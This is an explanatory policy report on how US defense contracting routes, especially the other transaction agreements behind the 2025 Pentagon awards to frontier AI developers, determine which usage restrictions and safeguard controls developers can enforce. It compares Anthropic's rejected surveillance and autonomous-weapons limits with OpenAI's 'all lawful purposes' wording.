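# How defense contract types shape the safety terms AI developers can enforce

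## What a prototype agreement is and which of its terms affect safety

On July 14, 2025, the US Department of Defense (DOD) announced awards to four companies that train large AI models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The awards, each worth up to $200 million, came from DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose job is to speed up the department's adoption of AI. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. DOD had already announced OpenAI's award on June 16.

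All four deals are other transaction (OT) agreements, which are federal agreements exempt from most procurement rules. Those rules supply many of the clauses in a standard contract, but the two sides of an OT agreement negotiate nearly all the terms, including what the military may do with a model, who may alter its safeguards and how either side can end the agreement. A developer can therefore ask for almost any protection, and DOD is equally free to refuse it or ask for the opposite.

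For more than a year, the public knew about these agreements mostly from press releases. Much of what is now known comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which drew on more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The agreements set up a much closer relationship than a software vendor has with a customer. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to brief DOD on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, to join simulated crisis exercises, and to forecast the risks of their upcoming products. In return, DOD could share test datasets, plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats.

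### The legal basis

10 U.S.C. 4021 lets DOD enter into "transactions (other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants)" for research, which is why these agreements are called "other transactions" (OTs). 10 U.S.C. 4022 extends this power to buying prototypes. Agreements under section 4022 are called prototype OTs, and all four of the 2025 awards are of this type.

Congress authorized DOD to use other transactions (OTs) for research in 1989, following a model NASA had used since 1958, and added prototypes a few years later. According to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), the aim was to let the department adopt commercial business practices and reach companies that would not sign a standard contract. In a March 2025 memorandum, the Secretary of Defense made OTs a default form of award on DOD's main pathway for acquiring software, according to MITRE's *DoW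 Other Transactions*.

A prototype does not have to be physical or new. The statutory definition covers proofs of concept, business processes, agile software development, demonstrations of operational utility, and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A military trial of an existing chatbot model fits that last category well. The project must also be directly relevant to making DOD personnel more effective or to improving systems that the armed forces use or plan to acquire.

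An official may use the authority only if one of four conditions holds:

- at least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent;
- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional defense contractor;
- sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive determines in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

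According to the Public Contracting Institute (2023), a company of any size counts as "nontraditional" if, for a year before the solicitation, it has held no DOD contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the federal cost accounting standards. A very large technology firm that sells mainly to commercial customers can therefore qualify. HigherGov's award records for OpenAI (*HQ08832590012*) and Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) list both firms as large businesses with significant nontraditional participation and no reported funding from outside the government. This suggests that the awards met the first condition on the list, which does not require cost sharing.

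If DOD expects to spend between $100 million and $500 million on a prototype, the head of the contracting activity must also find in writing that one of the four conditions is met and that using the authority is "essential to promoting the success of the prototype project". Before December 2024, a more senior official made that decision.

Despite the exemption, officials must use competition as far as practicable, and federal procurement ethics law still applies. An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must generally let the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, examine the records. But section 4022 neither requires nor forbids limits on how the military may use a prototype. *Exploring Other Transactions* (Evans, 2024) lists rights in technical data and agency audit rights among the standard requirements that do not apply, so both are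 negotiable.

An agreements officer signs for the government. The officer holds a written warrant, can bind the government only within the warrant's limits, and may also administer or terminate the agreement. Under DOD's guide, agreements officers should not copy earlier agreements or templates, but the released records show the same wording recurring across all four of the 2025 deals. The company chooses which of its legal entities is the party to the agreement. Anthropic holds its agreement as Anthropic PBC, while OpenAI's belongs to OpenAI Public Sector LLC. A July 2025 Department of Defense notice lists Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC, and by elimination the AIQ Phase award is xAI's. When the signatory is a separate unit, the agreement has to make clear which promises apply to the company that trains the model.

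### Ceiling and obligation

The $200 million figure is a ceiling, the most that DOD may spend under the agreement as it stands. The obligation, which is the money the government has legally committed, can be far smaller. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998, or 1 percent, obligated at signing. The awards to Anthropic and Google, the only others for which figures are available, started with the same amount obligated.

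At the time there was reason to expect the rest to follow quickly. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted the deal with large Pentagon technology contracts that advertise huge totals, stretch over many years and guarantee only a small part of the money, since OpenAI's project was due to finish in July 2026. It did not go that way. At the end of March 2026 HigherGov still showed about $2.0 million obligated, and the end date had moved to June 2027. (Money for classified work may not appear in such a record.)

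The gap affects both sides' bargaining over safety. A developer with only about $2 million committed to it would lose little guaranteed income from this agreement by walking away. Even the full $200 million was only 2 percent of the annual revenue that OpenAI claimed in mid-2025, according to Breaking Defense. But DOD has committed just as little, and it can withhold the remaining 99 percent until it likes the terms. The more valuable work comes through later amendments, and either side can use each one to reopen terms settled in the original agreement. The Intercept reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating such an amendment.

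### Four groups of safety terms

A safety term here means any contract term that affects whether a model is used, changed, monitored or withdrawn safely. These terms fall into four groups, and only those in the first are obviously safety rules.

**Use restrictions** forbid certain uses or allow them only under certain conditions. OpenAI amended its agreement in early 2026 and then published a clause under which DOD understands the agreed limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals". Most of the public argument between AI companies and the Pentagon has been about clauses like this one.

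Terms on **control of safeguards and updates** set who runs the technical protections around a model and who may change them. These protections, called a safety stack, include training that makes the model refuse certain requests and classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was willing to let the company build its own safety stack. OpenAI later described a cloud-only deployment in which it runs the stack itself.

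**Data rights** are the licenses that settle who may use, copy, change and share data and software. Anthropic said that under its 2025 award it would develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning it would train an existing model further on the department's material. The result combines a company's model with government information, so someone has to decide who keeps it. If DOD has the right to copy and retrain the adapted model, it may also be able to train it to stop refusing requests, regardless of the use restrictions. Rights over usage records also affect safety, because those records may be the only evidence of what the model did.

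**Termination** terms cover who may end the agreement, on what grounds and with how much notice. In February 2026, a week of open conflict between Anthropic and the Secretary of Defense ended with what Fortune called "the apparent cancellation of Anthropic's contracts" with the Pentagon and the wider government. The right to terminate helps a developer enforce the other terms it has negotiated. DOD may see that right as an operational risk, because units could lose a tool they rely on.

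### Written, detectable, remediable

A company's red line raises three separate questions: whether it is written into the contract, whether anyone can detect a breach, and whether anyone can act on a breach in time. Public debate tends to treat them as one, asking only whether the company "has" a red line in its contract.

It can be hard to establish whether a prototype agreement includes the developer's usage policy. When its award became public, OpenAI (2025) stated that all uses "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines", and a company official told Breaking Defense that those policies ruled out developing or using weapons. DOD's notice of the same award described prototypes for "warfighting". The company writes its usage policy and can change it. The policy binds the government only if the agreement incorporates it, which can't be determined from a press release.

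Released records can leave it unclear what the parties agreed to. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a released document, labeled as modification P00003 to OpenAI's agreement, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate page showed that both sides had signed a version of P00003 on February 6, 2026. OpenAI replied that the wording came from a draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the final text did not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said some days afterwards that it was not the final one. DOD then stated that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The two parties' matching accounts are some evidence that the phrase was left out, but neither had produced the final text when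 the article appeared, and the matching passage is blacked out in the February 27 version.

Outsiders have few other ways to learn the terms of OT agreements. The journalist Poulson has pointed out that these agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site. Section 4021 also shields proposals and confidential technical information from compelled release for five years. Senator Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that DOD had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". The parties can read their own agreement, so the secrecy mostly hurts Congress, the public and rival developers who would like to know what terms DOD has already accepted.

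The parties also have trouble detecting violations. The Intercept reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when asked, said he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. OpenAI maintains that its arrangement solves this problem because running and updating classifiers in the cloud will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This is better than having no view at all, but a classifier can examine only the text that passes through the model. A request to summarize one person's movements may look the same whether the purpose is a lawful investigation or forbidden surveillance, and the classifier cannot detect what an officer does with the answer.

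A developer that learns of a breach can complain, invoke whatever dispute process the agreement provides, or stop the service if it has kept the right and the technical means to do so, but none of these can reverse an airstrike that has already happened. Only a safeguard that blocks the request beforehand can act in time, and the government's objection is most serious when applied to safeguards of this kind. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that officials said it would be unworkable for the military to litigate individual uses with Anthropic "before or after the fact". A commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will respond, and voters did not choose the company that decides whether it does. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects for a different reason. She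 told The Intercept that decisions about guardrails in war are state obligations that private corporations should not be making.

The developers can draw part of their reply from DOD's own 2025 agreements, in which the department credits the companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and asks them to warn it about dangers in future models. If the companies know best where their models fail, that is a reason to let them keep some control over the safeguards after delivery. This argument supports control over safeguards against malfunction more strongly than it supports a veto over missions, though in practice the same classifier may both guard against malfunctions and block missions.

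## How the type of contract sets the starting terms

DOD can buy an AI model through an OT agreement or several kinds of standard contract, and the starting terms differ for each. In an ordinary commercial purchase, the company's own terms apply unless the government negotiates different ones, while in an OT the two sides have to write the terms themselves.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the public debate about Anthropic overlooked this choice. Contractors restrict the government's use of their products "all the time", she wrote in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* She says a company's power to do so depends on the acquisition pathway, the contract type and the terms the parties negotiate. Contract type usually means the pricing arrangement, such as a fixed price or repayment of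 costs. It affects safety mainly because the government can gain wider rights in software when it has paid for its development. The pathway has a broader effect because it determines which side has to ask for changes.

### The commercial license as a default

According to Tillipman, agencies most often buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for standard contracts. Part 12 covers products and services that companies already sell commercially. The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. The government can ask for broader rights, but the vendor has to agree and often wants something in return.

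DOD has a matching rule in the DFARS, its supplement to the FAR. Under DFARS 227.7202, officials acquire commercial software "under the licenses customarily provided to the public", unless those licenses conflict with federal procurement law or fail to meet users' needs. Officials may not require a vendor to grant additional rights. If DOD wants more, it has to negotiate, and the resulting license must list the software and each right the vendor has added. No standard clause supplies rights that the license omits, so the government has only the rights the license gives it.

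Both rulebooks are partway through a rewrite that President Trump ordered in April 2025. DOD, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, is making the change in two steps, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026). It first issued "class deviations", which contracting officers follow in place of the published regulation, and formal rulemaking comes next. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, in force since February 1, 2026, keeps the license rule. In the published regulation, DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy* (2026), commercial software "shall be acquired" under customary licenses. The new text rewords this as an instruction to officers to "acquire" it that way, with the same two exceptions.

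The FAR's wording has softened. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), the government "shall have only" the rights in the vendor's license. In the *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 12, it "should have only those rights", which a government lawyer could read as advice. The change may matter little when DOD buys directly from a vendor, because the DFARS still states without qualification that the license determines the government's rights.

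A proposed change to the FAR's standard terms for commercial contracts could matter more. It would alter the ranking that decides which document in a contract prevails when two conflict. Software licenses currently rank fourth, according to *Commercial Software Licensing*, a set of training slides for DOD software buyers. They rank below the description of what the government is buying, several paragraphs on matters such as payment and disputes, and a clause on compliance with laws. In its comments, the software trade association BSA objected that the new ranking would no longer mention software licenses and would put an unspecified set of other clauses above them. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, published its first formal proposals on June 23, 2026, and gave no date for final rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

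BSA was worried about intellectual property, but the ranking would apply to usage policies too. Part 12 lets DOD add clauses to commercial contracts through its own supplement, so DOD could write a clause permitting any lawful use. Under the proposed ranking, that clause could override a vendor's ban on surveillance.

BSA also said that some contracting officers are reluctant to attach commercial terms to a contract. Part 12 ties the government's rights to "the license contained in any addendum to the contract", so a company whose usage policy appears only on its website has a much weaker case than one whose policy is attached to the contract.

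Even a properly attached license must meet DOD's needs, and DOD decides what those needs are. According to LexBlog, a January 2026 DOD memo called for AI systems with no usage limits beyond those in statute. If DOD treats that as a need, a customary license with a surveillance ban no longer satisfies the rule. DOD still cannot take extra rights without the vendor's agreement, so a developer does not lose its terms by staying silent, but DOD can buy from a competitor instead.

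The rule also covers only commercial software. A model qualifies if the company has sold, licensed or offered it to the public. It still qualifies after a minor modification, meaning one that leaves its civilian function largely unchanged or that vendors customarily make. Training a public chatbot further on DOD data could count as minor, since AI companies sell similar customization to businesses, but it could also fall outside the definition if the resulting model serves a purely military function.

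Tillipman's claim that restrictions are routine is accurate for commercial licenses in general, but it is less helpful for judging the restrictions Anthropic wanted. Her article names no vendor that has barred the military from a type of mission, and the DOD slides give a more typical example, in which publishers restrict the transfer of licenses. Limits on transfer don't answer the government's objection to letting a company rule out lawful missions. However, the commercial license rule doesn't confine vendors to limits of that kind.

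### Buying through an existing contract

Many agencies get AI as an upgrade to software they already license, such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini. The existing enterprise agreement governs the new feature, even if the parties signed it before the feature existed. According to Tillipman, an agency that wants special terms for the AI has to renegotiate the whole enterprise deal, so the vendor's commercial terms usually stand. This suits a vendor that trains its own model, but when the vendor uses another company's model, that company's restrictions bind DOD only if the vendor has put them into the agreement.

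DOD can also order through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for the whole government. GSA runs a catalog of contracts, known as the GSA schedule, with prices and terms it has already negotiated. An office that orders from the schedule inherits the terms of GSA's master agreement and has little power to change them. A DOD office generally cannot override a vendor's usage policy that GSA accepted, and a vendor whose policy GSA left out has to take the matter up with GSA.

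The rewritten FAR Part 12 requires agencies to buy commercial products from existing government-wide contracts when those meet the need, which may send more purchases through the GSA schedule. DFARS 227.7202 does not apply to purchases under the schedule, so the vendor has to rely on the weaker FAR wording and on whatever terms GSA accepted.

GSA's own rules add some limits on vendors. In GSAR *552.212-4*, the agency's version of the standard commercial terms, a paragraph on unenforceable vendor clauses takes precedence over the vendor's license. GSA has also been drafting a clause for AI, though Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version retreats from an earlier demand for a license covering "any lawful Government purpose".

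### Negotiated contracts and OTs

Part 15 of the FAR covers contracts in which the agency negotiates with companies over their proposals. Tillipman considers it the standard route with the most room for custom terms, including those on usage, data rights and transparency. It is also slow, and she writes that agencies often avoid it for fast-moving AI purchases.

For commercial purchases above $9 million, contracting officers generally combine Part 12 with the procedures in Part 15, and Part 12 prevails where the two conflict. A large purchase of a commercial model would therefore still start from the vendor's license. If DOD pays a company to build a noncommercial model, there is no customary license, and the starting point is the standard DFARS data-rights clause. The clause's categories mostly limit copying and disclosure and let the government choose the missions. Unless the company negotiates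 a use restriction, DOD can put the model to any lawful use.

An OT has no standard terms that DOD or the developer can fall back on if the other rejects its proposed terms. Tillipman (2026) wrote in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the guardrails "are whatever the parties negotiate". The parties must also negotiate how to resolve disputes, because the Contract Disputes Act does not apply.

When an other transaction (OT) agreement doesn't mention a use, it is unclear whether that use is allowed. According to Tillipman, Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts have never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as use cases. The company can argue that DOD never bought those uses, while DOD can answer that the agreement never prohibited them. In a commercial purchase, the attached license would help settle the question. With an OT, the answer may depend on who runs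 the system. A developer that hosts the model can refuse a request, but it has much less control once the model runs on someone else's computers.

The events of February 2026 show how much the final terms depend on bargaining. Anthropic and OpenAI held the same kind of agreement with the same office, so the contract type cannot explain why OpenAI announced a deal on the day DOD broke with Anthropic. The companies' different requests partly explain it. Anthropic wanted exceptions that would bar certain uses even if they were lawful, while OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and tied most of its published limits to existing law.

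Each side also had leverage from outside the agreement. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. A developer that holds out against DOD could lose the contract to such a rival. But public pressure can push developers toward stricter terms. Within days of announcing its deal, OpenAI published new wording on domestic surveillance, which Tillipman attributes to a backlash that included a user boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees.

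Her pathway argument is therefore most useful to a developer in a commercial purchase, where DOD has to ask for any change to the license. In an OT, the developer has to get DOD to agree to each restriction.

### One restriction under five routes

Suppose a developer's usage policy forbids "mass domestic surveillance", and DOD wants to analyze Americans' data on a large scale, which it considers lawful. (If the analysis were illegal, the law would forbid it whatever the contract said.) The table shows what happens to the restriction under each route.

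| Route | Where the restriction would come from | Who can change it | If nobody raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The vendor's usage policy, as part of the license attached to the contract | DOD and the vendor together | The customary license is still the starting point, but the ban is hard to enforce if nobody attached the policy |
| Add-on to an enterprise license | The existing enterprise agreement | The parties to that agreement, usually by reopening the whole deal | The ban applies only if the existing terms already include it |
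| Order under the GSA schedule | GSA's master agreement, if GSA accepted the policy | GSA and the vendor; the DOD office has little say | DOD inherits whatever GSA settled |
| Negotiated contract (FAR Part 15) | A negotiated clause or, for a commercial model, the vendor's license | DOD and the vendor together | A commercial model keeps its license terms; a model built for DOD has no ban |
| OT | A negotiated term only | DOD and the developer, at signing or in any later amendment | There is no written ban, and the developer must rely on its control of the system |

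### What the government gives up on each route

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these choices from the buyer's side. It studied 13 AI purchases at DOD, GSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Auditors read program documents and 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved. The four DOD cases were an Air Force chatbot, an Army targeting system for combat vehicles, an Army program to build AI infrastructure, and Maven, which analyzes imagery to find potential targets. GAO chose the cases for variety, so its results do not generalize to all federal AI buying. The sample ends before the 2025 frontier AI awards, which the report covers only briefly.

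An agency can save time by using an existing contract, but it may then be unable to add safety terms. Senior VA officials told GAO that a FAR contract can take two years to award, and that by then the agency is no longer buying innovation. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help local communities plan for disasters, it avoided that delay by placing an order under an existing contract. However, the terms did not let officials require the vendor to test the system after the award.

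In other cases the government ran into problems because it had not specified the terms it needed. FEMA used a different AI system to assess storm and disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the results with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights at the start. DOD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, and have been adding performance requirements to later contracts. GSA received an unrequested chatbot as an extra feature of its building-maintenance software. GAO warned that agencies that accept AI this way without specific terms run a greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", in which a system becomes less reliable over time.

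These cases also support Tillipman's argument that commercial buying often leaves the government without adequate audit rights, data protections or safeguards against dependence on one vendor. A default that preserves a developer's usage policy can also preserve terms that prevent the government from checking how well the model works.

Commercial terms can be expensive as well. Proposals for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle included AI license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army turned them down and began looking for a cheaper licensing model. DOD can use refusal to buy as leverage under every type of contract.

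GAO saw a different trade-off in OTs and other agreements outside the FAR. The flexibility of these agreements can ease newcomers' worries about intellectual property, slow awards or having to set up special accounting systems. But GAO had found in earlier work that OTs risk being less accountable and transparent than FAR contracts. It contrasted this with guidance from the White House budget office, under which contracts for high-impact AI systems may need more transparency. GAO did not study the 2025 frontier agreements in depth, so its warning is about OTs in general.

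Officials at all the agencies told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI, and that vetted contract terms would help. None of the four agencies in the case studies required staff to record what they learned from AI purchases, including which clauses had worked. GAO recommended that each agency do so and share the results, and all four agreed. Such a record would be especially useful to DOD in OTs, where its negotiators have no standard terms to start from.

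## Writing limits on how the military may use a model

How much a use restriction in an OT agreement limits DOD depends on its wording. The two basic options are a free-standing prohibition, which bans a kind of use even where the law would allow it, and a clause that permits all lawful uses and refers to the laws and policies that already limit the military. In early 2026 Anthropic asked for the first, and OpenAI mostly accepted the second.

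The choice affects who decides, at the moment of use, whether a request is permissible. When a limit refers to existing law, DOD's own lawyers and commanders decide what the law permits, much as they would without a contract. Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A developer that disagrees has to use a disputes process that may take months or years, and it may not know which interpretation DOD is applying. Laperruque (2026), a surveillance specialist, points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying Americans' data from commercial brokers, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice.

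Someone still has to decide whether a request falls under a free-standing prohibition, and the officer using the model will usually decide first. But the answer depends on what the system is doing, and a developer that can see the use can judge that as well as the government can. According to Tillipman, Anthropic reportedly also wanted to keep the power to enforce its limits itself. The weak point of a free-standing ban is its definitions. "Mass domestic surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, so two parties could sign the same ban and later find that they meant different things by the term.

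### The January 2026 memo

Defense officials had been trying to widen the terms of use since the fall of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a department-wide order. In a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he directed the under secretary responsible for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which DOD procures AI services. The deadline was July 8, 2026, 180 days after the order.

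The order is one sentence on page five of a six-page document that is mostly about speed. Hegseth also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

The phrase "any lawful use" removes any narrower limit in the vendor's own policy. It adds no new limit, because the law binds DOD with or without a contract. Hegseth also wrote that DOD must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model trained to refuse a lawful request constrains the military just as a clause does.

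The memo gives orders to DOD officials but does not directly bind their suppliers. Existing agreements change only when both sides sign an amendment, and Hegseth did not specify whether officials had to reopen them. There appears to be no public accounting of whether DOD met the July deadline. By May, eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. That is some progress toward the goal, but the memo covers every contract for AI services, including many that get no news coverage.

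### What Anthropic asked for

On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive asked for two exceptions to the military's freedom of use, one for mass domestic surveillance and one for fully autonomous weapons, and gave a different kind of reason for each (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

Amodei argued that surveillance law is out of date. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do this for a very large number of people. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but objected to this domestic use, which he thought was legal only because Congress had not yet updated the law to account for the technology.

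He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He conceded that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with DOD on research to improve reliability, but DOD had not accepted. This exception could therefore lapse as the technology improves, whereas better models would only strengthen the objection to surveillance.

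It isn't certain whether Anthropic's 2025 agreement already banned the two uses or left them out. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted both uses in its contract terms and through safeguards in the model. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, also reports express prohibitions and adds that the agreement had no "all lawful use" clause. Neither party has published the text. If these accounts are right, DOD was asking Anthropic to give up protections that DOD had agreed to while Hegseth was secretary.

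The talks came closer to success than the public statements suggested. According to thezvi, who draws partly on private sources and is strongly critical of DOD's conduct, the two sides agreed on most of the new text. One obstacle was the phrase "as appropriate". DOD offered to affirm that it would keep appropriate human oversight and would retain the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this wording let DOD avoid the commitment, because DOD would decide what was appropriate. It might decide that a system should have no override because an enemy could exploit one. Fortune (2026) reported that, on the day of Amodei's statement, Anthropic said DOD's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

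According to thezvi, both sides then made concessions. DOD was ready to drop most uses of "as appropriate". Anthropic was willing to let its model work with material the government had collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the statute that governs wiretapping for intelligence purposes. They could not agree about analyzing large amounts of public and third-party data on Americans. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* supports this last point, reporting that Anthropic asked for an explicit term against collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location, browsing and financial data from brokers, and that the Pentagon refused.

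### Why DOD refused

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in a statement that Laperruque quotes. The accusation was heated, but it reflects a serious argument.

Congress writes the law on surveillance and weapons, courts can review how the government applies it, and the president, who commands the armed forces, answers to voters. Citizens who think the government should not buy location data can press Congress to forbid it. A company that writes the same rule into a contract gets the same result without a vote, in a document the public cannot read, and the next company may write a different rule. This was a practical concern in early 2026, when Anthropic's Claude models were the only AI tools permitted in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies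 for classified work* (2026). While that lasted, Anthropic's policy would in effect have been the military's policy for classified work that used AI.

Vague wording also increased DOD's worry that tools might not respond during an operation. Terms such as "mass" and "fully autonomous" are imprecise, and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for the vendor's lawyers to decide whether a request is allowed. A vendor that can enforce its own reading of the terms creates this worry even if it never intends to interfere. Tillipman believes the government accepted OpenAI's terms because their structure removes the risk that a vendor will disable a system during an operation.

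Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, added that the limits were unnecessary. He said DOD does not conduct unlawful domestic surveillance and has strict policies on human oversight of its weapons.

Amodei accepted much of DOD's premise. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said DOD was free to pick another supplier, and that Anthropic would keep its models available while DOD switched.

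The democratic argument is strongest against a company that keeps interpreting vague terms after it has signed. It is weaker against a precise ban that DOD officials, who answer to an elected president, accept in advance and could have declined. The worry about mid-operation failure is about who can switch the model off. The parties could write a free-standing ban and also forbid the vendor to suspend service during an operation, though there is no public sign that either side proposed this. DOD could then rely on the model during operations, and the developer would have a clearer claim in a later dispute but no way to prevent the breach.

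Michael's assurance did not answer Amodei's complaint about surveillance, because Amodei was objecting to conduct that is currently lawful.

### OpenAI's wording, phrase by phrase

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27 and published excerpts the next day. On March 2 it announced two additional sentences, which the parties had not formally signed at that point, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In September OpenAI told The Intercept that its red lines are "also reflected in our signed agreement", but the full text is still not public. A definition or exception elsewhere in the agreement could change the meaning of any phrase discussed here.

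The February text lets DOD use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI considers this safe because the law already excludes some uses. It says that DOD considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract explicitly says such surveillance is not a lawful use. The Intercept reads the same text as allowing any use that the government deems legal. The agreement cites FISA and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence activities, as safeguards, but their history favors the critics. Laperruque notes that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one provision of FISA, and ran large data-collection programs under the executive order.

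The clause on weapons has the same structure. OpenAI's stated red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exceptions. Under the published clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or DOD policy requires human control. If none of them does, the clause prohibits nothing. Warren (2026) points out that no law bars the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, so the clause depends largely on DOD's own policy. The contract also narrows OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, to decisions for which the same authorities already require human approval.

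The main policy on autonomous weapons is DOD Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each strike. OpenAI's agreement cites the version dated 25 January 2023. The company says the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that a later change would not loosen the limits.

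The date supports this reading only in part. It appears in a sentence about verification and testing, so there is a fair case that the 2023 testing standard continues to apply if DOD rewrites the directive. The ban on independently directing weapons is in a different sentence that refers to "Department policy" without a date, and DOD could argue that this means its policy at the time of use. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" don't support the reading, because they are part of the names of statutes that Congress has amended many times. According to thezvi, almost all the legal opinions rejected OpenAI's claim that the text locks in current law. Tillipman is more cautious and says nobody can assess the claim without the full agreement.

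The March sentences deal with surveillance. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws", lists the Fourth Amendment and two statutes, and rules out having the system "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. OpenAI presents this as a plain commitment that agrees with the law. On that reading, the opening words reinforce the ban. Tillipman thinks they could also limit the ban, so that the system may be used for any surveillance those laws allow. She leans toward the second reading because the rest of the agreement also defines its limits by reference to authorities that DOD interprets.

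OpenAI says the new language makes explicit that its tools will not conduct domestic surveillance, but the word "intentionally" raises a separate problem. In intelligence law, agencies routinely distinguish the people they target from those whose data they gather along the way, which they call incidental collection. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of those users were Americans, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the agreement defines "domestic surveillance" to include such foreseeable results.

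The second March sentence partly addresses this. In it, DOD "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, called this an improvement if DOD applies it in good faith, since current law lets intelligence agencies analyze such data freely. He then argued, as a hostile government lawyer might, that "The Department understands" could be weaker than "this limitation prohibits", because it states one party's view of a rule rather than setting a rule.

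Even so, DOD had agreed to a limit that appears to go beyond existing law, only days after it broke with Anthropic over such a limit. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Another explanation is that DOD objected less to a limit on surveillance than to a company that might enforce one against the department.

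The exclusion of intelligence agencies is harder to assess because OpenAI has not published a clause that contains it. The company says DOD "affirmed" that agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) will not use its services. That affirmation appears in OpenAI's description of the deal and in a post by Sam Altman that The Intercept (2026) quoted, but not in the two sentences that OpenAI presented as the new contract language. OpenAI says on its website that serving those agencies would take "a new agreement", while Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification", which would be easier because it only amends the existing deal.

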